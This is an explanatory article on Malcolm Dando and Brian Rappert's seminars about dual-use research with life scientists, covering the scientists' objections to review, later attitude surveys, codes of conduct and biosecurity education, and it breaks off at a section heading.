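# Dual-use education for life scientists: Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert's work and its lessons for machine learning

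## What is dual-use research, and how did Dando and Rappert ask life scientists about it?

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results or methods to cause harm. In the life sciences the worry is mostly about disease, since knowledge that helps prevent an infection may also help someone spread one. From 2004, Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter held seminars in university biology departments, first in the United Kingdom and then abroad, where they asked working scientists to discuss this problem. They found that few had given it much thought. The seminars led to teaching material for life scientists and offer a precedent for machine learning, whose researchers face a version of the same problem.

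Dando, a former laboratory scientist, took a doctorate in neuroscience and joined Bradford's Department of Peace Studies in 1979. According to his *Biographical Sketch*, he spent the 1980s on nuclear arms control and turned to biological weapons after the first Gulf War. Rappert was a social scientist in Exeter's sociology department.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The phrase "dual-use" has an older meaning in arms control that still causes confusion. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) explains that, in arms control, it refers to technologies intended for civilian use that also have military uses. A rocket that can carry either a satellite or a warhead is dual-use in this sense, and it is mostly up to governments to decide questions such as who may buy or export it.

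The same report also uses the phrase for legitimate biology that somebody else turns to bioterrorism, which is the meaning that matters here. The Royal Society's *Activities on reducing the risk of the misuse of scientific research* (2008) describes the concern as the misapplication of "information, products or technologies" from research. Because this includes information, a stranger can misuse a published paper whose author may never have had any contact with the military. Some of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever chooses the experiment and decides how to report it.

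Read literally, this definition covers a very large part of modern biology. In 2007 a US advisory board therefore defined a narrower class, "dual use research of concern". This is work that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to produce something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. A later National Research Council report on teaching adopts that definition but acknowledges that people still argue over the term "dual use".

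### Why the question came up in 2004

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), a treaty signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It allows research for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether work is lawful depends largely on its purpose, and the same technique may serve a permitted purpose or a prohibited one.

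Article IV obliges each member state to take any necessary measure "to prohibit and prevent" such weapons on its territory. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, stress that prevention is a separate duty from prohibition, and they treat education as part of prevention. The National Research Council's *Recognizing the Importance of Education* traces member states' support for education back to 1986, when the treaty's second review conference noted the importance of teaching people about its obligations. In 1996 the fourth conference called for the treaty's prohibitions to be included in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military courses. Twenty years after the 1986 conference, Rappert and colleagues described the educational activity that had followed such calls as rather modest.

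A series of events beginning in 2001 made the matter urgent. Negotiations on a protocol to verify compliance with the treaty collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. The attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters followed, and in November President George W. Bush proposed, among other national measures, a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. A year later the member states settled for a series of annual meetings on smaller topics, and devoted the 2005 meetings to the "content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists". Dando and Rappert (2005) presented their first results in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* to help the diplomats at those meetings.

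In 2001 an Australian team reported that it had unexpectedly made a mouse virus more lethal. This study, known as the mousepox experiment, became the standard example in dual-use debates.

The fullest response came from a National Research Council committee of the US National Academies, led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, appeared in advance form in October 2003. The committee observed that no national or international body had the authority to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began. It named seven classes of experiment that should have such a review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the committee proposed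 a review system based on institutions' existing biosafety committees and a new national advisory board.

The committee's first recommendation, though, was education. It held that biologists have "an affirmative moral duty" to avoid contributing to biological warfare or bioterrorism. It limited that duty to reasonable steps and left the research community to decide what those were, which makes sense only if the community knows there is something to decide.

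### Three kinds of code

The diplomats' chosen topic was also vague, because "code of conduct" had become what Rappert (2007) called a "generic umbrella phrase" for several different things. *Towards a Life Sciences Code* (Rappert 2004) had already sorted these into three types.

A code of ethics states ideals. The American Society for Microbiology's 1985 code, for instance, obliged members to discourage any use of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind", but left them to decide what that covered. A code of conduct in the strict sense provides advisory guidelines on how to act and is meant to make people notice implications of their work that they might otherwise miss. A code of practice sets enforceable rules and is part of a wider system of professional or legal regulation.

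Graham Pearson, who had run the British government's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, argued in *A Code of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2004) for a code of practice built into existing British health and safety law. Under that law, an employer facing prosecution who has not followed an approved code must show that they complied in some other way. Rappert was more cautious. He thought that an enforceable code that merely repeats legislation risks being redundant, and that nobody should presume any code is useful. He wanted a code's promoters to say first whose behaviour they hoped to change, and how. For a code aimed at practising scientists, that meant finding out how those scientists thought.

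### Why a seminar and not a questionnaire

Dando and Rappert had interviewed some British life scientists in 2002 and 2003 and found little awareness of dual-use issues. A survey therefore seemed unsuitable. People new to a subject may misunderstand the questions, interpret them differently or dismiss them, and the resulting percentages would not show this. They also feared that scientists would feel threatened by questions about misuse and become defensive. One-to-one interviews would have allowed more discussion, but Dando and Rappert also wanted scientists to question each other.

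Dando and Rappert settled on a form of focus group, a method in which a moderator leads a small group through a set of topics and studies the conversation. A normal focus group has five to nine members, but they used the regular seminar series that most university departments hold, where the audience averaged 25. Audiences ranged from about ten to a hundred people and were usually below forty.

A drawback of the larger groups was that in some sessions many people never spoke. Rappert and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed this. Departments expected their staff to attend the series, so people came who would have skipped an event advertised as being about biological weapons. Postgraduates sat alongside professors and the people who ran the ethics teaching. A department would also have to carry out any future security measures as a group, with its usual mix of assertive and reticent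 members, so it made sense to listen to it as a group.

Rappert and Dando had difficulty finding departments to host their seminars. They approached 85 departments in 75 universities, but several had no seminar series. Between October 2004 and May 2005 they ran 25 seminars, including two pilots, with 24 in the United Kingdom and one in Germany. They report over 600 British participants in *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*. Departments that agreed to host were probably more interested in the subject than those that did not, so the sample is more likely to overstate awareness than to understate it.

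Each session lasted about an hour. The presenters promised not to identify any person or institution and asked permission to record, and nobody objected. The two presenters then analysed the transcripts independently. This gave some protection against relying on one person's reading of an ambiguous remark, but both had also moderated the seminars, and no outsider took part in the analysis. The first published analysis covers the two pilots and 15 of the later seminars. Dando and Rappert judged the remaining seminars to be consistent with it.

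The analysis covered six questions about the threat, the contribution of the life sciences to it and the case for various kinds of review. The moderators did not ask anyone these questions directly. They inferred the answers from what people said during the discussions, and counted how often different speakers made versions of the same argument. The transcripts therefore cannot be used to estimate what proportion of life scientists held a given opinion.

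### What they asked

The seminar covered contentious experiments and their oversight, but not laboratory security or staff vetting. Its later version began with the mousepox experiment. The presenters described the result and asked whether such an unforeseen finding should have been published in the *Journal of Virology*, a specialist journal. Then they asked whether it should also have appeared in *New Scientist*, a magazine for general readers, where one of the Australian researchers had explained that the team wanted to warn people. They next pointed out that similar results had been published earlier without any fuss, and asked what options there were for publishing such work.

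They then asked whether the experiment should have been done at all if someone had recognised the danger beforehand. Broader questions followed about whether scientists should always try to anticipate where a line of work may lead, and whether it would be helpful or dangerous for countries around the world to set up oversight committees of the kind the Fink report proposed. The last topic, codes of conduct, was the one on the diplomats' agenda. It came on the ninth slide, and the opening questions provoked so much discussion that the presenters rarely got beyond eight to ten slides in the hour.

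### How the questions changed

Dando and Rappert arrived at this order through much trial and error. At first they tried to find the point at which scientists would begin to worry. They started with the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, to which they expected few objections, then discussed how quickly such methods were improving, and then offered the effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus as an extreme case. The approach failed because so many participants thought the work was bound to happen anyway, so it hardly mattered how alarming an experiment was.

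So the researchers dropped the slides on speed and on influenza and challenged the inevitability argument directly. They first added a slide on the recent growth of US biodefence spending, hoping someone in the audience would notice that governments choose what to fund, and hence what science gets done. Nobody raised the point. The researchers then made it themselves, with a slide that compared the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money newly available for likely weapon agents. Dando and Rappert report that openly contradicting the argument in this way rarely produced much discussion and tended to stop any conversation already under way.

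Asking people why they thought as they did, and waiting before challenging them, worked. The moderators would restate a claim, say what they took it to imply and invite the speaker to correct them. They challenged the claim only after a participant raised something relevant, such as how research gets its funding, and then asked how that fitted with it. They also learned to use common arguments to challenge each other. Some scientists said that nobody can stop results from spreading once the work is done, while others said that publication is fairly safe because a paper alone seldom allows anyone to repeat the work. If both views came up in one room, the moderators got the people who held them to discuss them with each other, and if only one came up, the moderators raised the other themselves.

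The *New Scientist* question was useful in a similar way. Nearly every British audience favoured publication in the scientific press, usually because "we need to know", and the discussion could easily have ended there. Asking about a popular magazine made people say who "we" were, and they disagreed sharply about that.

Rappert and colleagues acknowledge that keeping their own opinions out of the discussion had drawbacks. Important points often went unmade if no participant thought of them. The moderators were never sure how far to correct factual mistakes, because correcting them often would have turned the session back into a lecture. Since most audiences knew little about the policy debate, the facts and quotations on the slides strongly shaped the discussion.

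Dando and Rappert noticed another limitation only late on. They had adjusted their questions from session to session to draw out sceptical specialists. Many of those questions no longer served their purpose when one of the last British audiences consisted largely of first-year biology students, who leaned towards restrictions.

### Beyond the United Kingdom

From autumn 2005, Dando and Rappert took the seminar to countries where they expected different answers. They thought the Dutch habit of making science policy by consensus might reduce resistance to oversight, that Americans would worry more about bioterrorism, and that South Africa, with a recent offensive weapons programme and pressing health needs, might differ from both. They expected to have to rebuild the slides for each country, but the discussions resembled the British ones closely enough that the same way of questioning worked.

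| Country | Seminars | How they came about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 4 | The national academy endorsed the project, but only half of the eight planned sessions took place |
| South Africa | 7 | Chandré Gould of the Institute for Security Studies arranged them over two weeks in May 2006; 249 people attended |
| United States | 12 | Mostly through personal contacts, at major research universities and related organisations, nearly all with biodefence funding |
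| Finland | 2 | The foreign ministry found the hosts; 40 people attended one session and 17 the other |

None of these is a representative sample, and the American one leans heavily towards institutions with a stake in the subject. By late 2006 Rappert and colleagues had counted 51 seminars with about 1,500 participants in six countries. (The 2005 paper includes the German session in the original 25, which would make the total 50 rather than 51.) Dando later put the running total at more than 2,500 people in 13 countries.

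## What did the life scientists know, and what did they argue?

The mousepox experiment was famous among people who worked on biological weapons policy. Dando and Rappert showed it at every seminar, and so few biologists recognised it that they began asking audiences directly if they knew of it. They wrote that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of it, which would be more than two people in an average-sized seminar of 25.

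Knowledge of one experiment is a crude measure of awareness, because a biologist could have thought hard about misuse without reading about the Australian mice. The 10% is also a rough estimate, since the presenters only gradually began asking the question. But other evidence points the same way. Rappert and colleagues went through 24 British seminars and counted the people who mentioned anything relevant that the presenters had not told them, such as the history of biological weapons, a current policy or a provision of arms control law. They found 19 people, three of whom had their facts wrong. Most of the others made only a passing remark, for instance that the Soviet Union once had a weapons programme. More than 600 people attended these seminars and many never spoke, so some may have known more than they said.

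Participants almost never mentioned the BTWC, and those who did rarely understood it. Hardly anyone mentioned that many leading journals already reviewed manuscripts on security grounds, even though the presenters asked about such reviews. Dando and Rappert were most struck that nobody explained how advances in biology might help someone make a weapon, even to reject the idea.

Some participants saw bioterrorism as a political means of frightening people, or thought that the money for biodefence would do more good if spent on tackling the causes of terrorism. Most believed that the danger lay with terrorists who would use cheap, simple methods or with laboratories in countries that did not regulate them. They also took an interest in ethics in general. One called value-free science a myth and complained that ethics lagged far behind scientific advances.

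### Two ideal types

To make sense of the discussions, Dando and Rappert used the sociologist Max Weber's concept of an "ideal type", in which "ideal" does not mean desirable. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified and one-sided model that a researcher can compare with messier real cases.

Dando and Rappert's "security-conscious" scientist believes that biological weapons are a real threat and that the life sciences could contribute to it. This scientist thinks institutions should review research for possible misuse, both before a project starts and before its results are published, and that national and international review systems could work. The "classic open science" type sees little evidence of a threat, or that the life sciences contribute to one, and considers all these reviews undesirable and unworkable. Dando and Rappert also imagined types in between, such as a scientist who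 doubts the threat but would accept some light controls as good public relations. One participant did argue that an advisory board might be worth having if it made the public more confident in science.

Dando and Rappert doubted that many participants held either set of views in full, because few had thought about the subject enough. So they looked at which type the arguments made in the seminars resembled, and concluded that the classic type clearly prevailed. They wrote that they would be greatly surprised if another British seminar produced a different result.

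The evidence for this is good but less clear than it looks. Every argument in Dando and Rappert's published tallies, which cover 15 seminars, is an objection to review. It is unclear from the paper whether no argument in favour came up five times or whether they did not count arguments in favour. They describe some participants as willing to consider a national system, but report that counter-arguments came up much more often. The moderators may also have affected the counts, because they chose the cases, supplied most of the facts and sometimes raised an argument themselves to test its opposite. Scientists who favoured restrictions may have preferred not to say so in front of the whole department.

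### The seven most common objections

Seven objections came up more than ten times each. Dando and Rappert thought some were easy to answer but others would remain a problem for anyone designing a review system.

| Objection | What it was an objection to | Dando and Rappert's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone will do the experiment anyway | Pre-project review | Relatively easy to dismiss |
| The results will get out anyway | Prepublication review | Scientists can prevent disclosure if necessary |
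| Scientists are under pressure to publish | Prepublication review | Conceded |
| Nobody can judge the dangers objectively | National review system | Scientists would need a great deal of convincing otherwise |
| Controls will hold back good research | National review system | Avoidable with care |
| People will evade the system | National review system | Conceded |
| British life scientists already face too much regulation | National review system | Conceded that participants felt this |

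The argument that research is inevitable dominated the discussion of whether anyone should review projects in advance. One participant said that if Wimmer's team had not synthesized poliovirus, someone else would have. Another compared stopping an idea, once proposed, to stopping the sun from rising. Many participants seemed to Dando and Rappert to see themselves as very small cogs in a system they had little control over.

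Dando and Rappert do not explain why they found the inevitability argument easy to dismiss, but their questions about funding suggest a reply. If governments choose which work to pay for, no particular experiment is bound to happen at a particular time. Even if a result will come eventually, it matters who produces it, when, and with what precautions, since a few years' delay might be long enough to develop a vaccine. Some participants themselves relied on timing when they defended dangerous experiments as a way to prepare countermeasures in advance. By the same reasoning, defenders may benefit if attackers get a result late. The inevitability argument is much stronger where a technique is cheap and many groups are close to the same result, because one laboratory's restraint then delays the result very little.

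Participants made a similar argument about publication, saying that researchers move to new jobs every two or three years and take their expertise with them, and that anything interesting ends up on the internet. The presenters described similar results that had appeared without any fuss, a story they had heard but could not verify. Some participants still insisted that a good magazine editor would have noticed, although in the story none had. A participant who had worked in defence pointed out that a closed laboratory would not leak in this way, which supports Dando and Rappert's view that disclosure is preventable.

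The moderators also heard, between five and ten times, that publishing is fairly safe because papers are so hard to replicate. One scientist explained that in practice you end up contacting the other laboratory to learn the technique. This argument is hard to reconcile with the belief that the results will spread regardless, because if the whole method reaches everyone, the difficulty of replication offers little protection. Both claims can be true only if what the papers leave out is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, and it moves with the researchers. A former member of the team could then repeat the work, while a stranger with the article could not. That would be a reasonable argument against censoring papers, but the concern would then be who trains in which laboratory.

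The pressure to publish is a different sort of objection, because it explains why scientists publish but doesn't show that publishing is safe. When a moderator repeated a remark from an earlier seminar that the rule was now "publicise or perish", the participants agreed. Participants in another seminar said that funding bodies wanted them to hype their findings, and many disliked having to do it. Dando and Rappert accepted that blocking a paper could damage its author's career. Reviewers who ignore this are asking individual scientists to risk their careers to protect everybody else.

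The objection that nobody can judge the dangers objectively has held up well. Participants said that scientists would never agree on what to regulate, and that many applications are not obvious when a project is being planned. Dando and Rappert pointed to a University of Maryland scheme in which reviewers first use a detailed questionnaire to sort projects by how dangerous they are, leaving the large majority to local committees, and then weigh the harms and benefits to society of the rest. But Dando and Rappert acknowledged that the scheme would depend on whether anyone could do the second step credibly. The 2014 article *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* makes the same criticism of later American proposals, which set out assessment procedures but did not specify how to weigh future benefits against future harms.

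Scientists also disagree about which research counts as dual-use. *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on American life scientists, describes 82 respondents whose current research fell into one of seven official categories of potentially worrying experiments. Of these, 30% did not consider their research dual-use. Some may have been right, because the categories only identify work that deserves a closer look. But a review that relies on scientists to report their own dual-use work would miss these respondents' projects.

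Dando and Rappert were probably too quick to dismiss the worry that oversight would hinder good research. The National Academies cite a 2006 study of American rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government regulates. All 28 scientists who responded said they had dropped at least one project because of the rules. Reviewing manuscripts seems to have hindered research much less. The American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened more than 16,000 papers for potential misuse. Authors modified four, and two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full details of their methods. These figures could mean that the review was sensibly light, or that it caught very little.

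The evasion argument took two forms. Some participants said that only honest scientists would submit their plans to a committee, while a terrorist could work in a garden shed. This misses the point, because dual-use research is reviewed in case honest scientists produce something a terrorist can use. Others said that researchers would simply move to a country without such controls. That objection is better, but it would be much weaker if many countries adopted similar controls.

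### Audiences that answered differently

The clearest exception was the British seminar for first-year biology students, who leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. This single session is weak evidence that scientific training teaches people to oppose restrictions. The students also had less to lose from restrictions, because they had no grants to win or papers to publish.

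In two of the four Dutch seminars, people voiced misgivings about publishing the mousepox result. Only three of the 24 British seminars were comparable, with more than one member of staff suggesting early on that some limit on publishing might be appropriate. Four seminars are too few to establish a national difference, and Rappert and colleagues treat the contrast as only suggestive.

South African audiences differed from one another far more than British ones did. Of seven seminars, two were overwhelmingly receptive to proposed controls and three overwhelmingly critical, and any of these five would have been an outlier in Britain. Participants questioned the presenters' motives in five of the seven seminars, which happened only twice in the 24 British ones. In the three critical sessions, some participants saw bioterrorism as an American preoccupation and the presenters as its agents. Rappert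 and colleagues admit they never found a good way to open this view to discussion.

Several people in a typical American seminar knew about biosecurity policy or the history of biological weapons, whereas in British seminars, often nobody mentioned either. Yet the Americans responded in broadly the same way as everyone else. They were not noticeably keener on biodefence spending, and repeatedly complained that it took money from other areas of health research.

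The better-informed Americans did not object to oversight any less, which suggests that lack of information was not the only reason scientists objected, and that a lecture supplying the missing facts will probably not change many minds. The comparison cannot prove this, because nearly all the American institutions received biodefence funding and their staff had other reasons to resist controls. The rest of each audience may also have known little. Scientists may still need the facts, since they cannot decide what to do about a risk they have never heard of.

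### What later surveys found

The best-known attempt to get figures from a larger group is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), conducted with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Between early August and early October 2007, the AAAS emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of its members in the life sciences, and 1,570 completed it. Because the response rate was only about 16%, the committee warned against generalising to all American life scientists. People already concerned about misuse were probably more likely to reply. The questionnaire also began with an explanation of dual-use research, so the results could not show how many respondents already knew what it was.

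The respondents took the risk more seriously than the seminar audiences had. On average, they saw a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years, although half of them put it at 10% or less. About 15% (260 of the 1,744 who answered) said they had already dropped projects, ended collaborations, kept results to themselves or otherwise changed how they worked because of such concerns. This was more than some committee members had expected. The committee was not sure it was good news, because a few respondents' comments suggested that they saw foreign colleagues as a security risk.

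On policy, the respondents wanted scientists to govern themselves:

| Proposal | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The scientist leading a project should make the first assessment of its dual-use potential | 87% |
| Professional societies should have codes for dual-use research | 82% |
| Students should receive teaching on dual-use research | 68% |
| Institutions should make training mandatory for scientists | 55% |
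| Dual-use research needs more federal oversight | 26% |
| There should be restrictions on publishing findings with dual-use potential | 21% |

These people accepted that there was a problem and that scientists should deal with it, but most did not want the government to step in or anyone to restrict what they published, so they fit neither ideal type. Their support for codes was rather abstract, as 66% did not know whether their own societies had one that covered dual-use issues.

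Swiss scientists took a similar position but were less keen on codes. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, describe discussions that the Swiss Academy of Sciences organised with 46 scientists in the hope of writing a code of conduct. Awareness was low except among those who worked with dangerous pathogens or in synthetic biology. Most participants thought the risk of misuse very low and doubted that a code would be useful, but almost all of them supported efforts to raise awareness. The academy published a brochure instead of a code.

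Researchers also found little awareness in other countries, including Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, argue that not much has changed since. They cite a 2022 survey based on iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, in which only 41% of respondents understood the term "dual-use". This figure is discouraging because iGEM has its own safety and security programme.

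The most careful recent study is *Unmet Expectations*, by Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025). In January and February 2022 they surveyed researchers at one leading American university who directly manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Of the 347 people they contacted, 183 responded. They excluded respondents who had rushed or failed an attention check, which left 127, including 27 faculty members.

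To keep the questionnaire short, Greene and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups answered the same questions, each about a different topic: laboratory accidents (35 participants), deliberate misuse of biological material from the laboratory (37), and information release (33), meaning the publication or sharing of results that others then use to cause harm. The remaining 22 participants answered different questions, such as which kinds of harm they had ever considered.

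Of those asked about each risk, 70% had received training on accidents, but only 13% (about five people) on deliberate misuse and 7% (about two people) on information release. Most participants also said their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered misuse or information release.

When Greene and colleagues asked participants whether considering the risks of their work was unofficially their responsibility, 71% at least slightly agreed for accidents, 82% for deliberate misuse and 93% for information release. They also asked how often a typical scientist in the participants' field should consider each risk, and how often the participants did so themselves. Only one of 24 non-faculty researchers met their own standard for deliberate misuse, and four of 22 did for information release. Faculty did somewhat better, with one of seven meeting their standard for misuse and four of six for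 information release, but these samples are tiny.

Perhaps most of these researchers had little to worry about, since they generally worked with low-risk organisms. Of the 91 who answered, 71 thought that carelessness in their laboratory could do little or no harm. Greene and colleagues suspect that some were underestimating the risk, because work can produce dangerous information without involving a dangerous pathogen. They acknowledge that a small survey at one university cannot represent all life scientists. But they doubt that replies from the people who did not respond would have made the results more encouraging, because those people were probably less interested in the subject.

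Career pressure, which the British audiences had complained about 17 years earlier, was still a problem. Only seven participants thought it encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought it discouraged them. Participants also expected information-release risks to become harder to deal with as a project went on. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the burden at 2.4 on average while designing the research and 3.3 while writing it up, when scientists have already done the work and need to publish it.

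## Why did they put education before codes of conduct, and has the teaching worked?

When the BTWC's member states discussed codes of conduct for dual-use research in 2005, delegations suggested that a code should require scientists to investigate the foreseeable security consequences of any proposed research, and then to check their data at every step for unexpected ones. But most of the scientists Dando and Rappert met had never considered how anyone might misuse their work, and many thought restraint was futile. Rappert and colleagues argued that scientists who believe someone will do any given experiment, and that the results will get out somehow, will find it hard to consider a code that questions both beliefs.

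Who writes the code also matters. The member states had agreed that everyone with a legitimate interest should help develop codes, and that codes work best when people know and understand the principles behind them. Scientists who have never heard of the treaty cannot contribute much to a code that supports it. If officials write one without them, scientists who already complain of too much regulation will probably see it as more regulation. Rappert and colleagues therefore wanted to teach scientists about the problem first, so that they could help write the codes and put them into practice.

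Dando and Rappert still saw a use for codes, and asked the treaty's 2006 review conference to add them to a list of important measures that already included legislation and the physical protection of laboratories. Their hopes for teaching were modest, and they thought it "quite unrealistic" to expect much from adding one lecture to a standard course.

Education does not always have to come before a code, because people can learn about a problem by drafting a code for it. The Swiss academy never produced its code, but preparing for one still got scientists talking about misuse. The argument for teaching first is mainly a reason not to send a finished code to scientists who have never discussed the problem and expect it to change what they do.

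### Codes and the treaty today

The best-known recent model is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, issued in 2021 by Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Governments and institutions can use the ten principles in the guidelines to write or amend their own codes. One principle is education and training, so the guidelines treat teaching as something a code should provide for.

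Progress within the treaty has been slower. In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen it. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group meets for fifteen days a year from 2023 to 2026 and decides by consensus, and the member states had hoped it would finish before the end of 2025. CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, recorded that delegations at the February 2026 session agreed on a paragraph encouraging countries to carry out awareness-raising and education at home. But neither that session nor the next, in August, produced more than a procedural report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the draft was still being revised at the end of August, with a deadline in December.

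Because the group works by consensus, a dispute over another part of the draft could still hold up the paragraph on education. Even if the member states adopt the paragraph, it will only encourage education, as they have done since 1986.

### From the seminar to the classroom

By late 2006, Rappert and colleagues had concluded that the seminars raised awareness effectively but not efficiently. Two experienced people had to travel to every department that hosted one. The group needed material that other people could use, so they had to decide what a lecturer new to the subject should try to do.

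Teachers could tell scientists what to think or help them work through the questions themselves. The first approach suits subjects such as the storage and transport of pathogens, which have rules a teacher can explain, but there is no rule for deciding whether the mousepox result belonged in a popular magazine. Rappert and colleagues leaned towards the second approach, partly because scientists wanted to govern themselves and partly because contradicting an audience had tended to end the discussion. But a class that reasons carefully may still conclude that journals should publish everything, and a teacher who counts that as a failure is telling the class what to think.

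Dando and Rappert's first product was a video of the seminar they gave at the New York Academy of Sciences on 28 March 2006, which the academy filmed and put online. Because the video recorded only one audience's arguments, they linked each slide to a page that explained why they had asked the question, gave anonymous exchanges from other seminars and suggested further questions. They found the filmed discussion less lively than most, no doubt partly because of the recording equipment. Asking participants why they held their opinions had worked best in the seminars, but Dando and Rappert could not do this with people watching the video.

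The second was a role-play, which they developed with Marie Chevrier of the University of Texas at Dallas, who had designed such exercises before. Students on the same course are likely to have more similar views than a department's staff, so assigning roles ensures that the class hears a range of opinions. Each player received a page describing a character's general outlook, with a motto but no script. The police officer, for example, does not understand all the science but has to enforce the law. The science reporter and the Greenpeace scientist were assigned to ask the others awkward questions, which left the lecturer less moderating to do.

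They tried it out on 22 people at an American university, with two people playing each of eleven roles. Participants liked it, and one senior scientist said that playing a role makes you realise how different other people's views are. But some found it hard to argue for a position they disagreed with, and even with a role to play, graduate students did not assert themselves in front of confident professors.

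Rappert and colleagues then shortened the instructions and let players give their own opinions after giving their characters'. They added roles, including a university press officer and a biotechnology industry representative. They also split the densest slides into simpler ones, wrote linking sentences between topics, and made the words "Why?" and "What implications?" appear after the main questions to remind the lecturer to ask them. These changes were sensible, but Chevrier and Dando had presented the exercise themselves, so the pilot did not test whether a lecturer without their experience could run it.

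The largest product was the Education Module Resource, which the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre's *Educational Module Resources (EMR)* describes as 21 lectures with notes, references and videos. Bradford made it with Japan's National Defence Medical College and the Landau Network-Centro Volta in Italy. Lecturers take what they need and adapt it, which makes it easier to fit into a crowded degree but leaves them to decide whether students discuss anything. Bradford later added a textbook in 2015 and a handbook on team-based learning in 2016. In team-based learning, students prepare before class, take a short test alone and again as a team, and then spend most of the session solving problems together.

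The Italian and Bradford groups also surveyed biosecurity teaching at European universities and tried out the lectures at some of them. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* reports that students and staff generally knew little about dual-use issues but were interested and had challenging debates. Interest in a trial session does not get the subject into a degree, though, and in *Biosecurity and Bioethics Education* Revill found that many people teaching life scientists in the United Kingdom considered it of limited relevance.

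Newer teaching material takes the same approach. Olsen and Lee (2025), in *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, provide lesson plans for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research network. The plans cover a class, a journal club and a workshop, all built around fictional cases. In one case, a researcher trains a machine-learning model to predict which influenza subtypes the annual vaccine should cover, and worries that someone could use it to design a worse virus. Students read the case for ten minutes and discuss it for about half an hour. Olsen and Lee advise teachers to let a good conversation run even if they don't get through all the questions. The journal club ends with questions about the projects in participants' own research groups, whereas Dando and Rappert mostly asked scientists about other people's experiments.

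### What the teaching has achieved

Teaching might fail because universities don't offer it, because students don't learn from it, or because students learn from it but don't change their behavior.

Most universities seem to teach few of their life scientists about biosecurity. Olsen and Lee know of no required biosecurity course for general life science students, and most of the programmes they list are voluntary. An article published by IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, describes efforts around the world as fragmented, with wide variation in content and format. Greene and colleagues also found low levels of training at one American university. Because few life scientists have had any such teaching, their continued lack of awareness is weak evidence that it does not work.

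There is little evidence on what students learn. Participants in a seminar on the mousepox experiment presumably know about it afterwards, but Rappert and colleagues report no test of what they remembered or whether they reasoned any better. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Developing Metrics and Measures for Dual-Use Education* found little material on how to measure success, or even what baseline to use. It looked for methods in business ethics, development aid, human rights training and environmental education. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* had also called for new measures of success. Mancini (2016), in *Education and Security*, was still working on tools for evaluating such teaching ten years after the first role-play.

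The best evidence on changes in conduct comes from outside biosecurity. In a randomised trial published in 2020, Dena Plemmons, Kevin Esterling and others held discussions inside laboratories about authorship and data management. The discussions improved how laboratory members talked to each other about ethics, but the researchers did not examine whether the members' research practices changed.

Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, tried to find out. At the University of Illinois, 19 laboratories, with 107 participating members in total, each held a 90-minute discussion about how they managed the data from their current projects, and the head of the laboratory took part. After an introduction of about 15 minutes, a facilitator who was not an expert in data management mostly let the members talk, occasionally asking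 a question or challenging what they said. Participants filled in the same questionnaire two to three weeks before the discussion and about four months after it.

This study did not randomise participants, so Plemmons and colleagues compared the changes with those in the control group from the earlier trial. Participants' ratings of how relevant ethics discussions were to their work rose by about one standard deviation, and their scores for understanding why a laboratory needs a data plan rose by about one and a half. These are very large effects for a single conversation, but they are self-reported. The university had also invited 968 laboratory heads, so the laboratories that took part were unusually willing.

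The written plans changed much less. Of the twelve laboratories that supplied documents from both before and after the discussion, nine had changed nothing relevant, two had made only small changes, and one had replaced a fairly standard plan with an informal note by the head of the laboratory. But Plemmons and colleagues report that, in interviews with nine participants more than a year after the discussion, some described changes that were not written into the documents. One laboratory had improved how it signed up for shared equipment and kept track of the data stored there. A graduate student said laboratory members had not really agreed that they needed to follow their plan until they talked about it.

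*Research integrity in practice* (2026) found something similar among researchers who took part in regular discussions of ethical dilemmas. They often said they had become more aware, but only one gave a concrete example of changing how they did research, which was to conduct fewer interviews.

These studies make it plausible that a good discussion can affect what a laboratory does, particularly when it concerns the laboratory's own work and includes the person in charge. The effect may well be weaker for dual-use research, because a laboratory soon suffers if it loses track of its data but may never find out that something it published was dangerous.

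### Does the teaching blame the wrong people?

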